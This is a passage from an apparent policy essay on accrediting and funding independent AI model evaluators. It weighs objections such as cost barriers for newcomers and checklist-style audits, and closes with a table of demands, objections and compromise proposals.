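Accreditation could worsen the shortage of evaluators if only established ones could afford it. A new organisation might be excellent at testing models but lack a compliance department or a record of past audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose matching the requirements to an evaluator's size, licensing evaluators for specific kinds of work and setting aside grants for newcomers. They also propose rotating assignments among qualified evaluators, although a company with a dangerous new model might reasonably prefer the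 most experienced team.

Another risk is that evaluators will fill in the forms without much thought. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a profitable industry will reduce its work to quick checklists. They suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are simulated. This would test whether evaluators notice problems in cases they think are routine, which paperwork can't do.

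Critics also disagree about which risks the available experts should work on. Kalkar and colleagues object that American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses, such as AI tutors in schools or software that screens job applicants. They have a point, because a model that can't help build a weapon may still treat applicants unfairly. But cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists are scarce, and it makes sense to use them where a mistake could kill many people. Education and employment need different specialists, so governments could train both groups without making them compete for the same jobs.

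| Demand | Who makes it | Main objection | Middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name evaluators and disclose their conflicts | AI Evaluator Forum, in AEF-1; Brundage and colleagues | Too few experts have no ties to the companies | Keep shareholders from leading audits; let others with ties do narrow tasks and disclose them |
| Publish access, time and scope | *Audit Cards*; ISED | Details could help attackers or competitors | Publish the access level, the number of days and the broad risk tested |
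| Let evaluators publish without approval | Adan and colleagues | Reports could contain errors or secrets | Give companies a fixed time to correct facts, limit redactions to agreed categories and send disputes to an arbitrator |
| Protect independent researchers | Stanford HAI; Brundage and colleagues | Criminals could pose as researchers, and nobody might be liable for harm | Protect only people who follow published rules |
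| Separate payment from evaluation | Kalkar and colleagues; Tech Policy Press | A compulsory fund needs a new law and new institutions | Let the company pay while a regulator or independent committee chooses |
| Have auditors check confidential evidence | Brundage and colleagues | Standards are weak, and an audit may reassure people too much | Start with AAL-1 or AAL-2 and print the level on every report |
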